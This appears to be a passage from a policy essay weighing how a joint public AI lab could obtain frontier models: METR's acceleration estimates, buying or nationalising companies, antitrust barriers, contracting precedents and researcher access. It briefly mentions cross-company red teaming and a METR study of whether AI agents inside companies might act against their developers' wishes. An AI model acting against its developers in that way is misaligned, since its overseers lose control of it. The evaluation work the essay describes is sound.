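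METR's central estimate is that Anthropic is improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on choices in the analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

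For example, suppose a company is four months ahead of a joint lab and doubles its pace, while the lab continues at the old one. After a year, the company has made 24 months of progress by the old standard and the lab has made 12, so the company's lead has grown from four months of progress to 16. The company covers that distance in eight months at its new pace, so the lab is now eight calendar months behind instead of four, and the lag will keep growing by six months every year.

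If the lab doubles its pace too, the difference in ability stays the same and the lag in calendar time falls to two months. The outcome therefore depends on whether the lab's researchers have AI assistance as good as the company's. They could use open models, or rent closed ones for as long as the supplier allowed, but not the models a company keeps for itself.

Developers behind the frontier seem to be keeping up so far. Epoch AI earlier estimated that open models lagged the frontier by three months on average, the figure Abecassis and colleagues relied on. Its average for 2026 is four months. The lag would have grown much more if the whole frontier had doubled its pace while open developers stayed at their old one. Open developers may have sped up too, or Anthropic's acceleration may not be typical of the frontier. The gap may also have widened mainly between internal models, where outsiders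 cannot measure it.

A joint lab would also find it hard to learn the companies' methods. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because it "could accelerate other AI developers". A joint lab would be one of those developers, so it would have to rediscover this knowledge, hire people who have it or make a deal with a company.

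### What a lab behind the frontier could still do

The cheapest way for a state to get a model a few months behind the best is to download an existing one. This is a serious problem for the blueprint, because a public lab could spend €35 billion and produce something worse than Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model. Abecassis and colleagues reply that licences can restrict military or commercial use, and that governments may stop companies from publishing their strongest models. Governments have not yet done so. According to Mozilla, the US government debated banning open weights in the summer of 2026 and decided against it. Nobody can recall weights that users have already downloaded, but a country that relies on them has no guarantee that it will be able to download a newer model. It may also hesitate to use a Chinese model in its tax system or its army.

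If a foreign supplier cut off access, a joint lab that trains its own models would leave member states with a model that they understood and could keep improving. The model would not need to be the best in the world. Mozilla finds that closed models can handle tasks that take a person 8 to 12 hours, and that open models reach that level about four months later. For shorter tasks, either kind is good enough. Even a year's delay would not do much harm to most work in a hospital or a ministry.

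Work on neglected languages and public services would also be useful even if the lab lagged behind the leading companies. So would much safety research, though researchers would miss dangers that appear only in the newest systems. Governments would gain staff who understand how frontier training works, which would help them regulate companies.

Other aims require the lab to be at the frontier. A lab seven months behind in cyber capabilities cannot reliably defend its members against attackers who use the newest models. It would have little power to slow a race that others are leading, and it could not set the safety standards for systems it did not know how to build. Domestic businesses would benefit less than the blueprint aims for, because customers with the most valuable tasks will pay for the best model. Interconnects describes open models as in perpetual catch-up for this reason, though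 they bring large savings once they can do a given task.

Abecassis and colleagues partly accept this. They say the partnership would be worthwhile even if its models fell short of the frontier, because it would leave behind trained people, datasets and infrastructure. But they insist that only frontier-competitive models would reduce members' dependency and weakness. This seems too strict about dependency. A country with a good model of its own can refuse a supplier's terms much more easily than a country with none, even if its model is a year old. Their claim about weakness is more convincing, since a rival with much better AI would keep its advantage.

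### Dependence on American chips

A lab that excluded every American AI company would still have to buy from American chip designers. Abecassis and colleagues acknowledge in their notes that sufficient computing power in practice "means U.S.-produced GPUs", and that their plan for European capacity assumes continued access to hardware sold largely by American companies. Nvidia is the obvious supplier, and Google also sells systems that use its own AI chips, but buying those would make the lab a customer of a frontier company.

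The US government could therefore limit the lab's growth through export controls, or demand a say in its work in return for a licence. Building an independent chip industry would take investment on top of the lab's budget, and probably many years. Relying on imported chips is still less dangerous than relying on a model that runs in someone else's data centre, because a company can switch off remote access overnight, while chips already installed would normally keep working. Members would keep their existing models and could go on training new ones, but the lab would fall further behind with each generation of chips it could not buy.

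## How could a joint lab take over companies' staff, compute and models?

A lab starting from nothing would probably spend years behind the frontier. States could avoid some of that delay by absorbing companies already at the frontier, which would also remove the lab's strongest competitors. The companies could agree to pool their work, governments could buy them or nationalise them against their will, or the lab could hire away their staff. Which staff, compute and models the lab would get depends on the route.

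| Route | What legally moves | What can go missing | What the company becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pooling | Whatever the agreement lists, such as some compute, access to weights or a licence to use trade secrets | Secrets that partners remember after the pool breaks up | A partner that can withdraw |
| Purchase of shares | Ownership of the company, which keeps its weights, data centres and contracts | Staff who resign, and suppliers whose contracts let them leave when the owner changes | A subsidiary of the lab |
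| Nationalisation | Shares or chosen assets, by force of law | Staff, goodwill, and anything held in countries that do not recognise the seizure | State property, with former owners claiming compensation |
| Hiring | Nothing the company owns; staff sign new employment contracts | Weights, compute and trade secrets, which all stay behind | A competitor with fewer staff |

A buyer can also purchase selected assets instead of the whole company. This avoids unwanted debts, but the buyer has to transfer each contract separately, often with the other party's consent. These transfers would matter a lot for OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their compute. Google DeepMind and Meta's lab belong to much larger companies, so a buyer would have to persuade the parent company to split off the lab, along with enough of the chips that the lab shares with the rest of the business.

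### Pooling by agreement

In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, Miles Brundage, who used to work at OpenAI, sets out a plan for the voluntary route. A growing coalition of companies and countries would combine their resources in one civilian project, possibly spread over several sites. The project would work first on security, then safety, and only then on making AI more capable. Companies would continue to exist, and smaller AI systems would stay outside the project.

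In the security stage, members would design chips and data centres that could withstand the most capable state hackers. Companies might form a joint venture to share a guarded site and its power supply, with each company keeping its own chips there. An agency such as the US National Security Agency would regularly try to break in. Brundage puts this stage first because someone would probably steal whatever a less secure project produced.

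In the safety stage, each company's experts would try to make the other companies' models misbehave (red teaming). The best person to find a fault in one company's model may well work for another. Brundage wrote that companies do not generally give competitors this kind of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have since tried it in a 2025 pilot, which *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) cites as an example of joint safety testing. Members of the project would also agree on shared rules for training stronger models and ask governments and the public how much risk to accept. Brundage suggests, as an example, a one-in-a-million chance of catastrophe for each new level of capability.

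In the capability stage, members would combine compute, engineers and secret methods to build one or a few systems. Brundage expects faster progress then, partly because no company has most of the relevant compute and companies' discoveries often seem to surprise their competitors. By Epoch AI's estimates for December 2025, pooling the compute of the five leading labs would have given one project about 3.6 times as much as OpenAI had.

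In the first two stages, a company could leave with its weights, chips and staff. The third stage is much harder to undo. Once company A's training method and company B's data have gone into the same model, nobody can separate them, and if B leaves, its engineers will still remember A's method. Brundage suggests dividing up knowledge within the project, so that one leak or defection would reveal only part of it. He admits that this might make it too hard for outsiders to trust the project. It would also lose some of the benefit of pooling, since engineers cannot combine ideas they are not allowed to see.

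Brundage calls the commercialisation of the results a key question but does not settle which results the project would give away and which ones companies could sell. A company that earns as much from its models as Anthropic does could hardly judge the plan without knowing whether it would be allowed to sell the joint model. If every member could sell it, they would offer the same product and probably compete away most of the profit, but if only one could, the others would have little reason to contribute their best work. Brundage does suggest ways to get companies to join, such as commitments that bind each member only once enough others have signed, but companies would still need to know the commercial terms before committing.

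### Would pooling break antitrust law?

Brundage, who says he is not a lawyer, suspects that governments would need to give special permission for at least some of his plan, because antitrust law has no exception for safety. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, suggests that this concern is justified. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts weigh the benefits and harms of most agreements between competitors, but they condemn a few kinds outright, including agreements to limit output. Felstead thinks that courts could also condemn outright a binding agreement between AI companies to pause development.

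Even if a court weighed the benefits, it might refuse to count safety among them. In a case Felstead describes, an association of engineers defended its ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected this argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Companies that lose such cases can owe three times the damage they caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials do not object.

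The third stage of Brundage's plan raises a problem similar to the one Felstead describes for pauses. Companies that gave up rival models to build one together would reduce the number of products on the market. They could argue that the joint model was a new product that none of them could have made alone, which would give them a better defence than they would have for a simple pause. The second stage carries less risk, though Lawfare, a legal publication, warns that sharing unreleased models and proprietary safety research may create more antitrust uncertainty than lighter forms of cooperation.

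Employees of leading AI developers often cite their lawyers' antitrust concerns as a central reason for not collaborating more, according to Just Security. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission added to these concerns in late 2024 by withdrawing their guidelines on collaboration between competitors, although they have since opened an inquiry into the subject. The International Center for Law & Economics notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have begun sharing information about attempts to copy their models, but are unsure how much the law lets them share. Pooling their models in a joint lab would involve far more sharing.

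A bill in the U.S. Senate, the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), would create an antitrust exemption for work on security threats to AI, including the theft of model weights. It could help with Brundage's first stage, but it is not designed for combining companies' research. Another possibility is the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2014) explains that Congress has made the DPA's antitrust protection for certain voluntary agreements between companies permanent. However, these agreements must help provide for the national defence, a condition poorly suited to a civilian project that shares its results with the world.

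The safest solution would be a new statute. Felstead points out that if Congress required companies to stop development at certain thresholds, they could not be guilty of conspiracy for obeying. The same reasoning should apply to a law that required them to work through a joint lab, though their participation would then no longer be voluntary. Other member states would also have to adjust their competition laws.

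The US government has shown little interest in having fewer AI companies. Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, said in March 2026 that the country was "blessed to have at least five frontier AI labs", according to Bloomberg Law's *Antitrust Agencies Should Be Wary of AI Scrutiny, Official Says* (2026).

### What would it cost to buy the companies?

Belfield considers nationalisation very unlikely because a government would have to either pay the market price, which he puts in the trillions of dollars, or take the companies without paying it and face strong legal and political opposition. The price would be an equal obstacle to a voluntary purchase.

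Bloomberg Law's *The Cold War Era Law at the Center of Hegseth’s Anthropic Threat* (February 2026) described Anthropic as a $380 billion company. At that price, the whole three-year budget suggested for a European lab would buy about 10% of Anthropic. Belfield mentions that the European Commission was reportedly considering a larger proposal in 2024 for €100 billion of AI research funding over five to seven years, which would buy about 30%.

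The February price is also out of date. In November, Anthropic offered shares for $56–63 billion in all. The whole company is worth roughly $600 billion if those shares are a tenth of it, or about $1.2 trillion if they are a twentieth. If OpenAI costs the same, the two companies together would cost between $1.1 trillion and $2.5 trillion, and the €100 billion would cover 5–10% of that. Belfield's "trillions" therefore looks about right for two companies, and buying Google DeepMind would raise the total.

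Buying Anthropic would also bring in some money, because the lab would own a business with fast-growing revenue and a large cash reserve. But the lab would take on Anthropic's compute contracts, and if it stopped selling to customers to focus on public purposes, it would lose most of the income meant to pay for those contracts.

The United States could probably borrow enough to buy one or two of the companies if it considered the matter urgent. Belfield notes that governments borrowed heavily for the world wars, the financial crisis and COVID-19, but refused to borrow trillions for clean energy, and he expects them to treat AI more like clean energy. Even if a coalition without the United States raised the whole price, it would still need permission from the US government, because American law has permanent provisions for reviewing foreign takeovers.

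A government might reduce the price of frontier companies by first restricting what they could do. Their owners would then sue over the restrictions, and the financial damage could spread well beyond those owners. Belfield notes that technology companies make up about a third of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, and that much of this value depends on their prospects in AI. He doubts that any US government would risk a stock market crash to get control of them.

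### Could a government compel the transfer?

The US government came close to using its legal powers to compel an AI company in February 2026. Anthropic did not allow the military to use its models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. Bloomberg Law's *US Warns Anthropic to Allow Unrestricted Use of AI by Military* (2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company until the end of the week to drop these limits and threatened to use the Defense Production Act (DPA) if it refused.

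Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, writes that the government's power under the Act to put its own orders first is well established. The government may also be able to make a company accept new contracts and to control how materials, services and facilities are distributed, though presidents have barely used the power over distribution since the Korean War. An order to supply Anthropic's model without the contractual limits could have gone either way in court, because the two sides would have disagreed about whether this was the same product on different terms or a new one. An order to retrain the model would have been harder to defend, because it would have looked more like a demand for a new product and might also have violated Anthropic's right to free speech.

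Neither order would have given the government ownership of Anthropic. The original DPA allowed the president to requisition property, but Congress let that part lapse in 1953, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2020). The power to put government orders first also excludes employment contracts, according to a later edition of the same report, so the president cannot use it to draft a company's researchers. The law's closest provision is a reserve of industry executives who have volunteered to work for the government in an emergency. A president who wanted to nationalise a frontier company would almost certainly need a new law.

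The existing powers may also shrink. Most of them were due to expire on 30 September 2026, and a temporary funding law extended them only to 11 December, according to the American Subcontractors Association's *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes a bill that would renew the law until 2031 but restrict priority orders to declared national emergencies, natural disasters and public health emergencies. A House committee approved the bill 41 to 0.

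The administration eventually appears to have dropped the DPA threat. It declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk and banned its products across the government. Lawfare considers these steps legally doubtful too. In July, Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that President Trump had still not invoked the DPA, but that AI companies felt they had to keep the government happy. Rozenshtein observes that a threat can change a company's behaviour without reaching a court.

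Belfield's prediction of political opposition has proved fairly accurate. Two Democratic senators, Elizabeth Warren and Andy Kim, objected to the threat within a day. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Threat From Hegseth Faces Democratic Criticism* (2026), Warren said that Congress had not passed the DPA to help officials "extort American companies".

His claim that the government has little interest in owning companies now looks weaker. In June 2026, Trump said that the United States might take direct stakes in companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares this to the position of the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders. By the following month, OpenAI had reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of its shares. *OpenAI's 5% stake pitch pulls AI deeper into Washington* (Wang, 2026) describes this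 as an attempt to ease political pressure. *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government* (Moon, 2026) adds that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wanted the other leading companies to do the same. Anthropic had not discussed a stake with the White House, according to *Anthropic, White House Have Not Discussed Government Stake in Firm* (PYMNTS, 2026).

A 5% stake in Anthropic would have been worth $19 billion at the February price. But a shareholder with 5% cannot direct a company's research or take a copy of its weights, and these shares would belong to the United States alone. The proposals would give Americans a share of the profits but leave the companies in private hands rather than absorb them into a joint lab.

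### What if the staff leave?

Neither buying nor seizing a company can make its researchers stay, and a purchase might give them enough money to leave. If Anthropic's 5,300 employees owned a tenth of the company, a sale at $380 billion would pay them an average of about $7 million each. Private buyers hold back part of the money until staff have stayed for several years. A joint lab could do the same, but it would then have to keep people who no longer needed the salary and no longer had shares that might multiply in value.

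Competitors would also try to recruit them. Felstead's 2025 paper cites a report that Meta hired one researcher from Apple with a pay package worth more than $200 million. About 60 such packages would cost as much as a year of the European lab's proposed budget, though companies usually spread the payments over several years. This is an extreme case, and most engineers earn far less. But perhaps a few dozen people know how to run the hardest parts of a large training project, and they are the ones who would get such offers.

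The security that Brundage wants in the first stage of the plan could make the problem worse by driving away some of the people needed for the third. Belfield writes that protection against hostile states usually requires staff to undergo intrusive questioning about their money and private lives, get approval for foreign travel, and work in windowless rooms without their phones. Many government sites also exclude foreign citizens, which an international lab could hardly do. Belfield expects such rules to severely reduce recruitment and retention and to slow research.

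Some evidence suggests that researchers would welcome more public control, including "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 employee letter on controlling the pace of AI research. Its 1,200 or so signatories are spread over several companies, and even if they all worked at Anthropic, they would be less than a quarter of its staff. Signing a letter is also a much smaller commitment than giving up shares and a familiar team. The letter shows that its signatories are willing to accept government coordination, but it is little evidence of how many would work for a government.

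In October 2026, Yoshua Bengio published an essay titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*. A joint lab would give people who took this advice somewhere to go. The people most willing to move would be those most worried about risk, so hiring might work better for a safety lab than for one that needed to reach the frontier quickly. A lab trying to reach the frontier would also need specialists in chips, data and large training runs. If the most worried employees left, the companies could stay ahead with fewer cautious people on staff.

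A joint lab could hire companies' staff without a takeover, an antitrust exemption or new powers of compulsion, and it could begin with ten people. California, where several frontier companies are based, does not enforce most clauses that forbid staff from joining a competitor. New employees could bring their skill and general experience, but not code or model weights, and they would still have a duty to protect their old employer's trade secrets. If a whole team moved and soon produced something very similar, their old employer would probably sue.

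If a joint lab bought a company and most of the company's researchers left, the lab would still own the weights, code, research records and compute contracts. But if the lab had no one who could train a successor, its model would within months be little better than those it could download for free. Models the company had kept to itself would stay ahead for longer.

The research records could last even longer. AI may also gradually make the loss of staff less damaging. It already speeds up Anthropic's research, so a lab with the company's best internal models and enough compute could probably continue some of the work with fewer people. The lab would still need staff who understood the training methods well enough to notice when the models made mistakes.

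## How would it work if companies built or supplied the models under contract?

A joint lab could avoid most of the difficulties of a takeover by leaving the researchers where they are. They would keep their employer and their shares while working on a model the lab paid for. Governments have long bought warships and satellites this way. The company could be a contractor, building a model for the lab to own, or a supplier of models it already had.

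### Commissioning a model

Forethought's draft treaty would create an organisation called Intelsat for AGI, which would rely on contractors and own whatever they produced, including the models. It is named after the body that governments set up in 1964 to run a shared network of communications satellites. Choosing a contractor would be a major decision, as would transferring intellectual property to a company that wanted to sell the results. The United States would hold 52% of the votes, enough to block a major decision but not to pass one alone.

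The organisation would pay for training runs three or ten times the usual size, partly to make companies want the work. Each would cost $20–66 billion by the bridge-power blueprint's projection for 2028, but Forethought expects the largest run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Ten times that is more than the US government spends in a year. Forethought concedes that spending even $1 trillion might be politically difficult, which is one reason it would like the project to start fairly soon.

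The draft sets no fee and does not cover the methods a contractor brings with it. If OpenAI trained the model using its existing code, the organisation would own the weights but might need OpenAI's permission to use that code again. The contract would have to include a licence for those existing methods. OpenAI would probably charge a lot for the licence, because it would let the organisation hire a competitor next time.

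### An AI project modelled on a fighter jet

Belfield proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and leading companies. The allies could include Britain, Canada, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and some European members of NATO. The companies could include the frontier developers, their cloud providers and the main firms in the chip supply chain: Nvidia, TSMC and ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print advanced chips.

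Belfield models his proposal on the F-35 fighter programme. The US government hired one lead contractor, Lockheed Martin, and firms from partner countries compete for subcontracts. The partner countries are in three tiers, which reflect how much each country pays, how much technology it receives, whether its firms can bid for work and how early it gets the aircraft. Britain, the only country in the top tier, put about $2 billion into development. Italy contributed $1 billion and the Netherlands $800 million, while countries in the bottom tier, such as Norway and Canada, paid $100 million to $200 million each. In an AI project, a top-tier country might get the model's weights, and a bottom-tier country might get remote access a few months later.

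Belfield expects the US government to make the decisions after notifying or consulting its partners, who would not vote. He considers unanimity, one vote per state and votes weighted by contributions, but thinks each could lead to gridlock or leave the United States outvoted. Allies and companies would protect themselves by negotiating terms before they joined, and by leaving if those terms no longer suited them. The Netherlands would have a lot of influence because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, while a country that contributed only money would have much less.

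Companies would take part because they could profit. Belfield argues that the government would want willing partners, since reluctant ones might sue, and that investors are already prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on frontier AI. It would be easier to bring that money into a larger project than to replace it with taxes.

The partnership would begin with a pilot. Companies would already have ordered the current generation of AI chips, so the governments would promise to buy the next generation before it existed. Contractors would use these chips to build a cluster in the United States, protected by American security agencies, and train a frontier model on it. During the pilot, the partners would also have to show that they could assess risks properly and resist spies from other states. If the pilot succeeded, they would buy another generation of chips and train a larger model.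 They would repeat this decision every one to two years.

Eventually, chip companies would sell their best chips to the partnership first, or for a period only to the partnership. Belfield stresses that this would not be a ban on private frontier development. Companies could buy the older chips once the partnership had moved on to newer ones, and could adapt the partnership's models for their own customers. But a company that had to train on older chips would fall behind, so for that company the effect might not differ much from a ban.

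Belfield compares this partnership with private development and with a purely American government project. He ranks it first on five of seven criteria, including safety and legitimacy, second to the national project on security, and last on feasibility. His feasibility ranking looks even more justified now than when he wrote in 2024. Given how much Anthropic alone has since committed to future compute, a new public buyer might find that companies have also reserved much of the next generation of chips.

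The F-35 is also a smaller precedent than the proposal suggests. Belfield puts its initial research and development cost at $400 billion, similar to his estimate for a cluster capable of a 10²⁹ FLOP run. That figure appears to cover the whole acquisition programme, including more than 2,400 aircraft. Development alone cost about $55 billion. Allies have therefore shared a development programme costing tens of billions of dollars, but an AI project could need several times as much before it had anything to distribute.

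### What the buyer cannot see

A company bidding for the contract would know how good its unpublished methods were, while the lab would have to judge them from demonstrations. If training ran late, the lab might not know whether the problem was hard or the company had moved its best engineers to its own products. The lab could test the finished model, but the company might have tuned it to the tests. Some faults would appear only in unusual situations, perhaps after the lab had made its last payment.

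The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, handled this problem well. DuPont, a chemical company with no previous experience of reactors, designed and built the plutonium-producing reactors at Hanford in Washington State. The physicists at the University of Chicago who had worked out the process reviewed its designs, so the government had its own experts on the science while DuPont supplied the engineering. DuPont's engineers also corrected the physicists, who expected about 1,500 fuel tubes to be enough, and insisted on room for 2,004. When the first reactor started in September 1944, a by-product of fission unexpectedly suppressed the reaction, and the project needed the extra tubes to reach full power.

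Companies have most of the scientific knowledge in frontier AI, as well as the engineering skill. A joint lab that hired a contractor would need some staff of its own who had trained large models and could tell a good explanation for a delay from a bad one. A few dozen might be enough. They would be expensive, but they should be much easier to recruit than a whole frontier team.

### What happens to the losing bidders?

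If the lab wanted a company already at the frontier, it would have about five American candidates, and some might decline. Competition would weaken after the first contract. In the F-35 programme, Lockheed and Boeing each built and flew a demonstration aircraft before the Pentagon gave the whole project to Lockheed in 2001, leaving it as the only possible supplier of the aircraft. The government also paid General Electric and Rolls-Royce to develop a competing engine, but cancelled it in 2011 after spending about $3 billion.

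A joint lab could hold a similar contest fairly cheaply by giving two or three companies the same budget to train small models, then commissioning the full training run from the company with the best results. Performance at small scale is a reasonable guide to performance at large scale, although some abilities are hard to predict.

Keeping losing bidders in business would be harder. Under Forethought's limits on outside training, a company that lost the first contract would have little frontier work for its engineers. Many would leave, quite possibly for the winner, and by the second contract there might be only one credible bidder. The lab could prevent this by hiring two companies throughout, but would then have to pay for two training programmes. It could instead have one company train the model and another test it, so that at least two companies kept some of the necessary skills.

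Belfield's partnership would have less of this problem at first, because companies would still compete in the ordinary market during the pilot. The problem would return once the partnership started taking the best chips.

### Who pays when costs overrun?

Suppose a lab agrees to pay a company a fixed $10.5 billion for a training run that the company expects to cost $10 billion, but the run costs $15 billion. The company loses $4.5 billion unless it can save money. It will look for savings in whatever the contract specifies least clearly, which probably includes safety testing, because nobody can list in advance every test that a new kind of model will need.

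The lab could instead cover all the company's costs and add a fixed fee of $500 million. The company would then lose nothing by testing more, but it would have little reason to keep costs down. A fee set as a percentage of costs would be worse, since the company would earn more by spending more. US law bans such percentage fees in federal contracts.

For a frontier model, reimbursing the company's costs and paying it a fixed fee seems the safer choice, even though the public would bear any overruns. The Manhattan Project mostly worked this way. DuPont, which critics had accused of profiteering in the First World War, accepted a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman, which ran a uranium plant at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, received $22,500 a month plus a payment for each production unit. These fees were tiny compared with the cost of the work. The plan that President Roosevelt approved in December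 1942 itemised about $500 million of spending, but by the end of 1945 the project had spent about $1.9 billion, including $1.2 billion at Oak Ridge and $390 million at Hanford. The government was willing to pay because it wanted the bomb quickly, and the project tested one in July 1945.

The F-35 was late and over budget. In 2001 the plan was to buy 2,866 aircraft for $233 billion, or about $81 million each including development. By 2012 the plan was to buy 2,457 aircraft for $396 billion, or $161 million each. One reason was that Lockheed began production long before testing finished, and then had to modify completed aircraft as faults appeared.

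Belfield, who acknowledges the F-35's overruns, wants the partners to judge each stage before paying for the next. This would limit their losses, but if they had to order chips a year or more before delivery, they might have to order those for the second model before seeing how the first one performed. They could sell unwanted chips to other companies, though, which governments usually can't do with half-built fighters.

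### What the contractor learns

A contractor that carried out a training run ten times larger than any before it would learn things that nobody else knew, such as which data was useful and what went wrong at that scale. The lab would own the model, but the contractor's engineers could use these taxpayer-funded lessons in the company's next commercial product.

DuPont, which had a large chemical business to return to, gave up any patent rights from its work at Hanford and left the site in 1946. General Electric, which replaced it, was more interested in nuclear power and took the job partly because the government agreed to fund a nuclear laboratory that the company would run in New York State. By the 1960s, General Electric was one of the two leading American sellers of power reactors. A frontier AI company would be much more like General Electric than DuPont, because its work for the lab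 would be so close to its main business.

The lab could require the contractor to separate the public project from its commercial teams. But then the public project would not learn of the commercial teams' discoveries, and access to those would be one of the main reasons for hiring the company. It might be better to let knowledge move in both directions and ask for a lower price in return. Companies competing for the contract would offer a discount if they expected to learn a lot from it, but a company with no competitors would not need to.

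The buyer may also get too little technical information to manage without the supplier. The Pentagon did not acquire rights to much of the F-35's technical data, so it still depends heavily on Lockheed for maintenance. The estimated lifetime cost of operating and maintaining the American fleet rose from $1.1 trillion in 2018 to $1.58 trillion in 2023, although weak control over technical data is only one of the reasons. A joint lab that received model weights but no training code, data or records could run and adapt the model, but it would similarly depend on the company for a successor.

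### What different grades of access allow

A lab that did not need its own frontier model could avoid these problems by paying for access to an existing one. Two proposals for safety labs, the AI Safety Project and Chatham House's version of a CERN for AI, depend on this kind of arrangement. Their researchers could study only what the companies allowed.

The lowest grade of access is the public interface, or API. Researchers can send a model thousands of questions and study the answers, which is enough to measure how often it makes mistakes in Swahili or whether it gives dangerous advice. But companies put filters and safety training between the user and the model's full abilities. If the public version refuses to help design a weapon, researchers still do not know whether the underlying model could do it. The company may also change the model without warning, which may prevent other researchers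 from repeating the experiment.

Deeper access removes some of these limits while the model stays on the company's computers. The company might let researchers use a version without filters, train the model further, read the reasoning it writes before answering, or test an unreleased model. Researchers could then measure what a determined attacker might get out of the model, or check whether a little extra training would undo its safety measures.

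Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each granted this kind of access for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, letting METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning. METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might act against their developers' wishes. It found that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where noted in the report.

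The highest grade of access is to the weights. With them, researchers can trace how the model arrives at an answer and alter its internal workings to see what changes. If they have their own copy, they can repeat an experiment years later, even if the company has withdrawn the model. To prevent theft, the company could let researchers run their code on the weights inside its secure facility and take away only the results. This would allow most of the same research, but they would need the company's permission each time.

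Even with a model's weights, researchers may need the training data and the records of earlier versions to find out where a harmful behavior came from. Chatham House therefore wants a safety lab to have access to training datasets and other material on each model's design. It also suggests that an international lab could compare models from several companies, which no single company could do. Leading companies have promised to open their models to selected researchers, but Chatham House doubts that these promises will achieve much without regulation to support them.

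### METR inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny reports that in 2026 METR had access to more than a model at Anthropic, and also examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the company's own use of AI. The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff over eleven weeks, or about half a year of one person's time. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work. A joint lab could easily afford many such reviews, so the difficulty is getting companies to agree to them.

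Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes giving outside evaluators "employee-like access". It argues that they should see the safety evidence and publish their conclusions, because the company cannot publish all of it without helping malicious people or revealing commercially sensitive information. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and access to internal tools, according to Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, but it can demand redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data and model architectures. METR can say publicly whether it thinks the redactions are justified.

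METR's assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating describes less generous terms. Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it used that right to remove most of the key evidence. The assessment began in August, two months before Anthropic announced the employee-like arrangement, which may explain the difference. METR could disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. But some redactions were hard to describe without revealing the secret, and much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers cannot check whether METR chose the right one.

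The access was still valuable because it revealed information that outsiders could not have learned from the public report. In that report, published in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

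Anthropic redacted much more of the evidence METR relied on here than the four companies had in the earlier study, probably because this study was about how quickly a company was improving its models and why. Evidence about that is more useful to competitors than evidence about how models behave, which was the subject of the earlier study. A joint lab could therefore expect reasonably good access for safety research, but much less help in learning how to build a frontier model.

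A joint lab might also get less access than METR did. METR sent a small team and does not compete with Anthropic. A joint lab would have researchers from many countries, whose governments would want to know what they had found, and it might be training its own models. Anthropic compares its evaluators to the inspectors whom regulators station inside large banks, but those inspectors have legal powers, while METR was there because Anthropic had agreed to let it in.

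### CERN and Mistral

On 15 October 2026, CERN signed a statement of intent with the French AI company Mistral to build what CERN calls a Large Physics Model. The two would train it on billions of simulated particle collisions. Physicists currently use a chain of specialised programs to work out which particles a collision produced, and the model could replace the whole chain. It might also flag unexpected signals and help physicists assess designs for future detectors.

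This relationship is more equal than the one between a safety lab and a frontier company. Mistral knows how to train large models, while CERN contributes physicists, computing and data that no company could collect. CERN stores about an exabyte (a million terabytes) from the Large Hadron Collider and expects an upgrade around 2030 to increase the number of collisions tenfold. Mistral also risks little by sharing its skills, because a model of particle collisions would not take customers from its chatbots. A joint lab for medicine could be in a similar position if its members' health services contributed records that companies wanted to use.

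The agreement is still a plan. Reuters' *CERN and Mistral partner to build AI foundation models for physics* (2026) reports that the partners disclosed neither a timeline nor a budget. CERN's chief information officer says that the resulting capabilities should serve the whole physics community and "be shared", but the announcement does not specify who will own the weights or what Mistral may do with them. These terms would be much easier to agree on before training than after.

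CERN has worked with technology companies for much longer through its openlab partnership. Companies test products in an unusually demanding environment, and CERN tries new technology early to decide whether it might be useful. CERN describes openlab as neutral ground where it can work with more than one company at once. The partnership runs in three-year phases, the eighth of which began in 2024, so everyone has a regular opportunity to change the terms or leave. Openlab shows that companies will cooperate with an international laboratory for decades if they get something useful in return. However, those companies were helping a customer, and a frontier joint lab could become a competitor to the AI companies that supply it.

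### If a supplier leaves or keeps its best models

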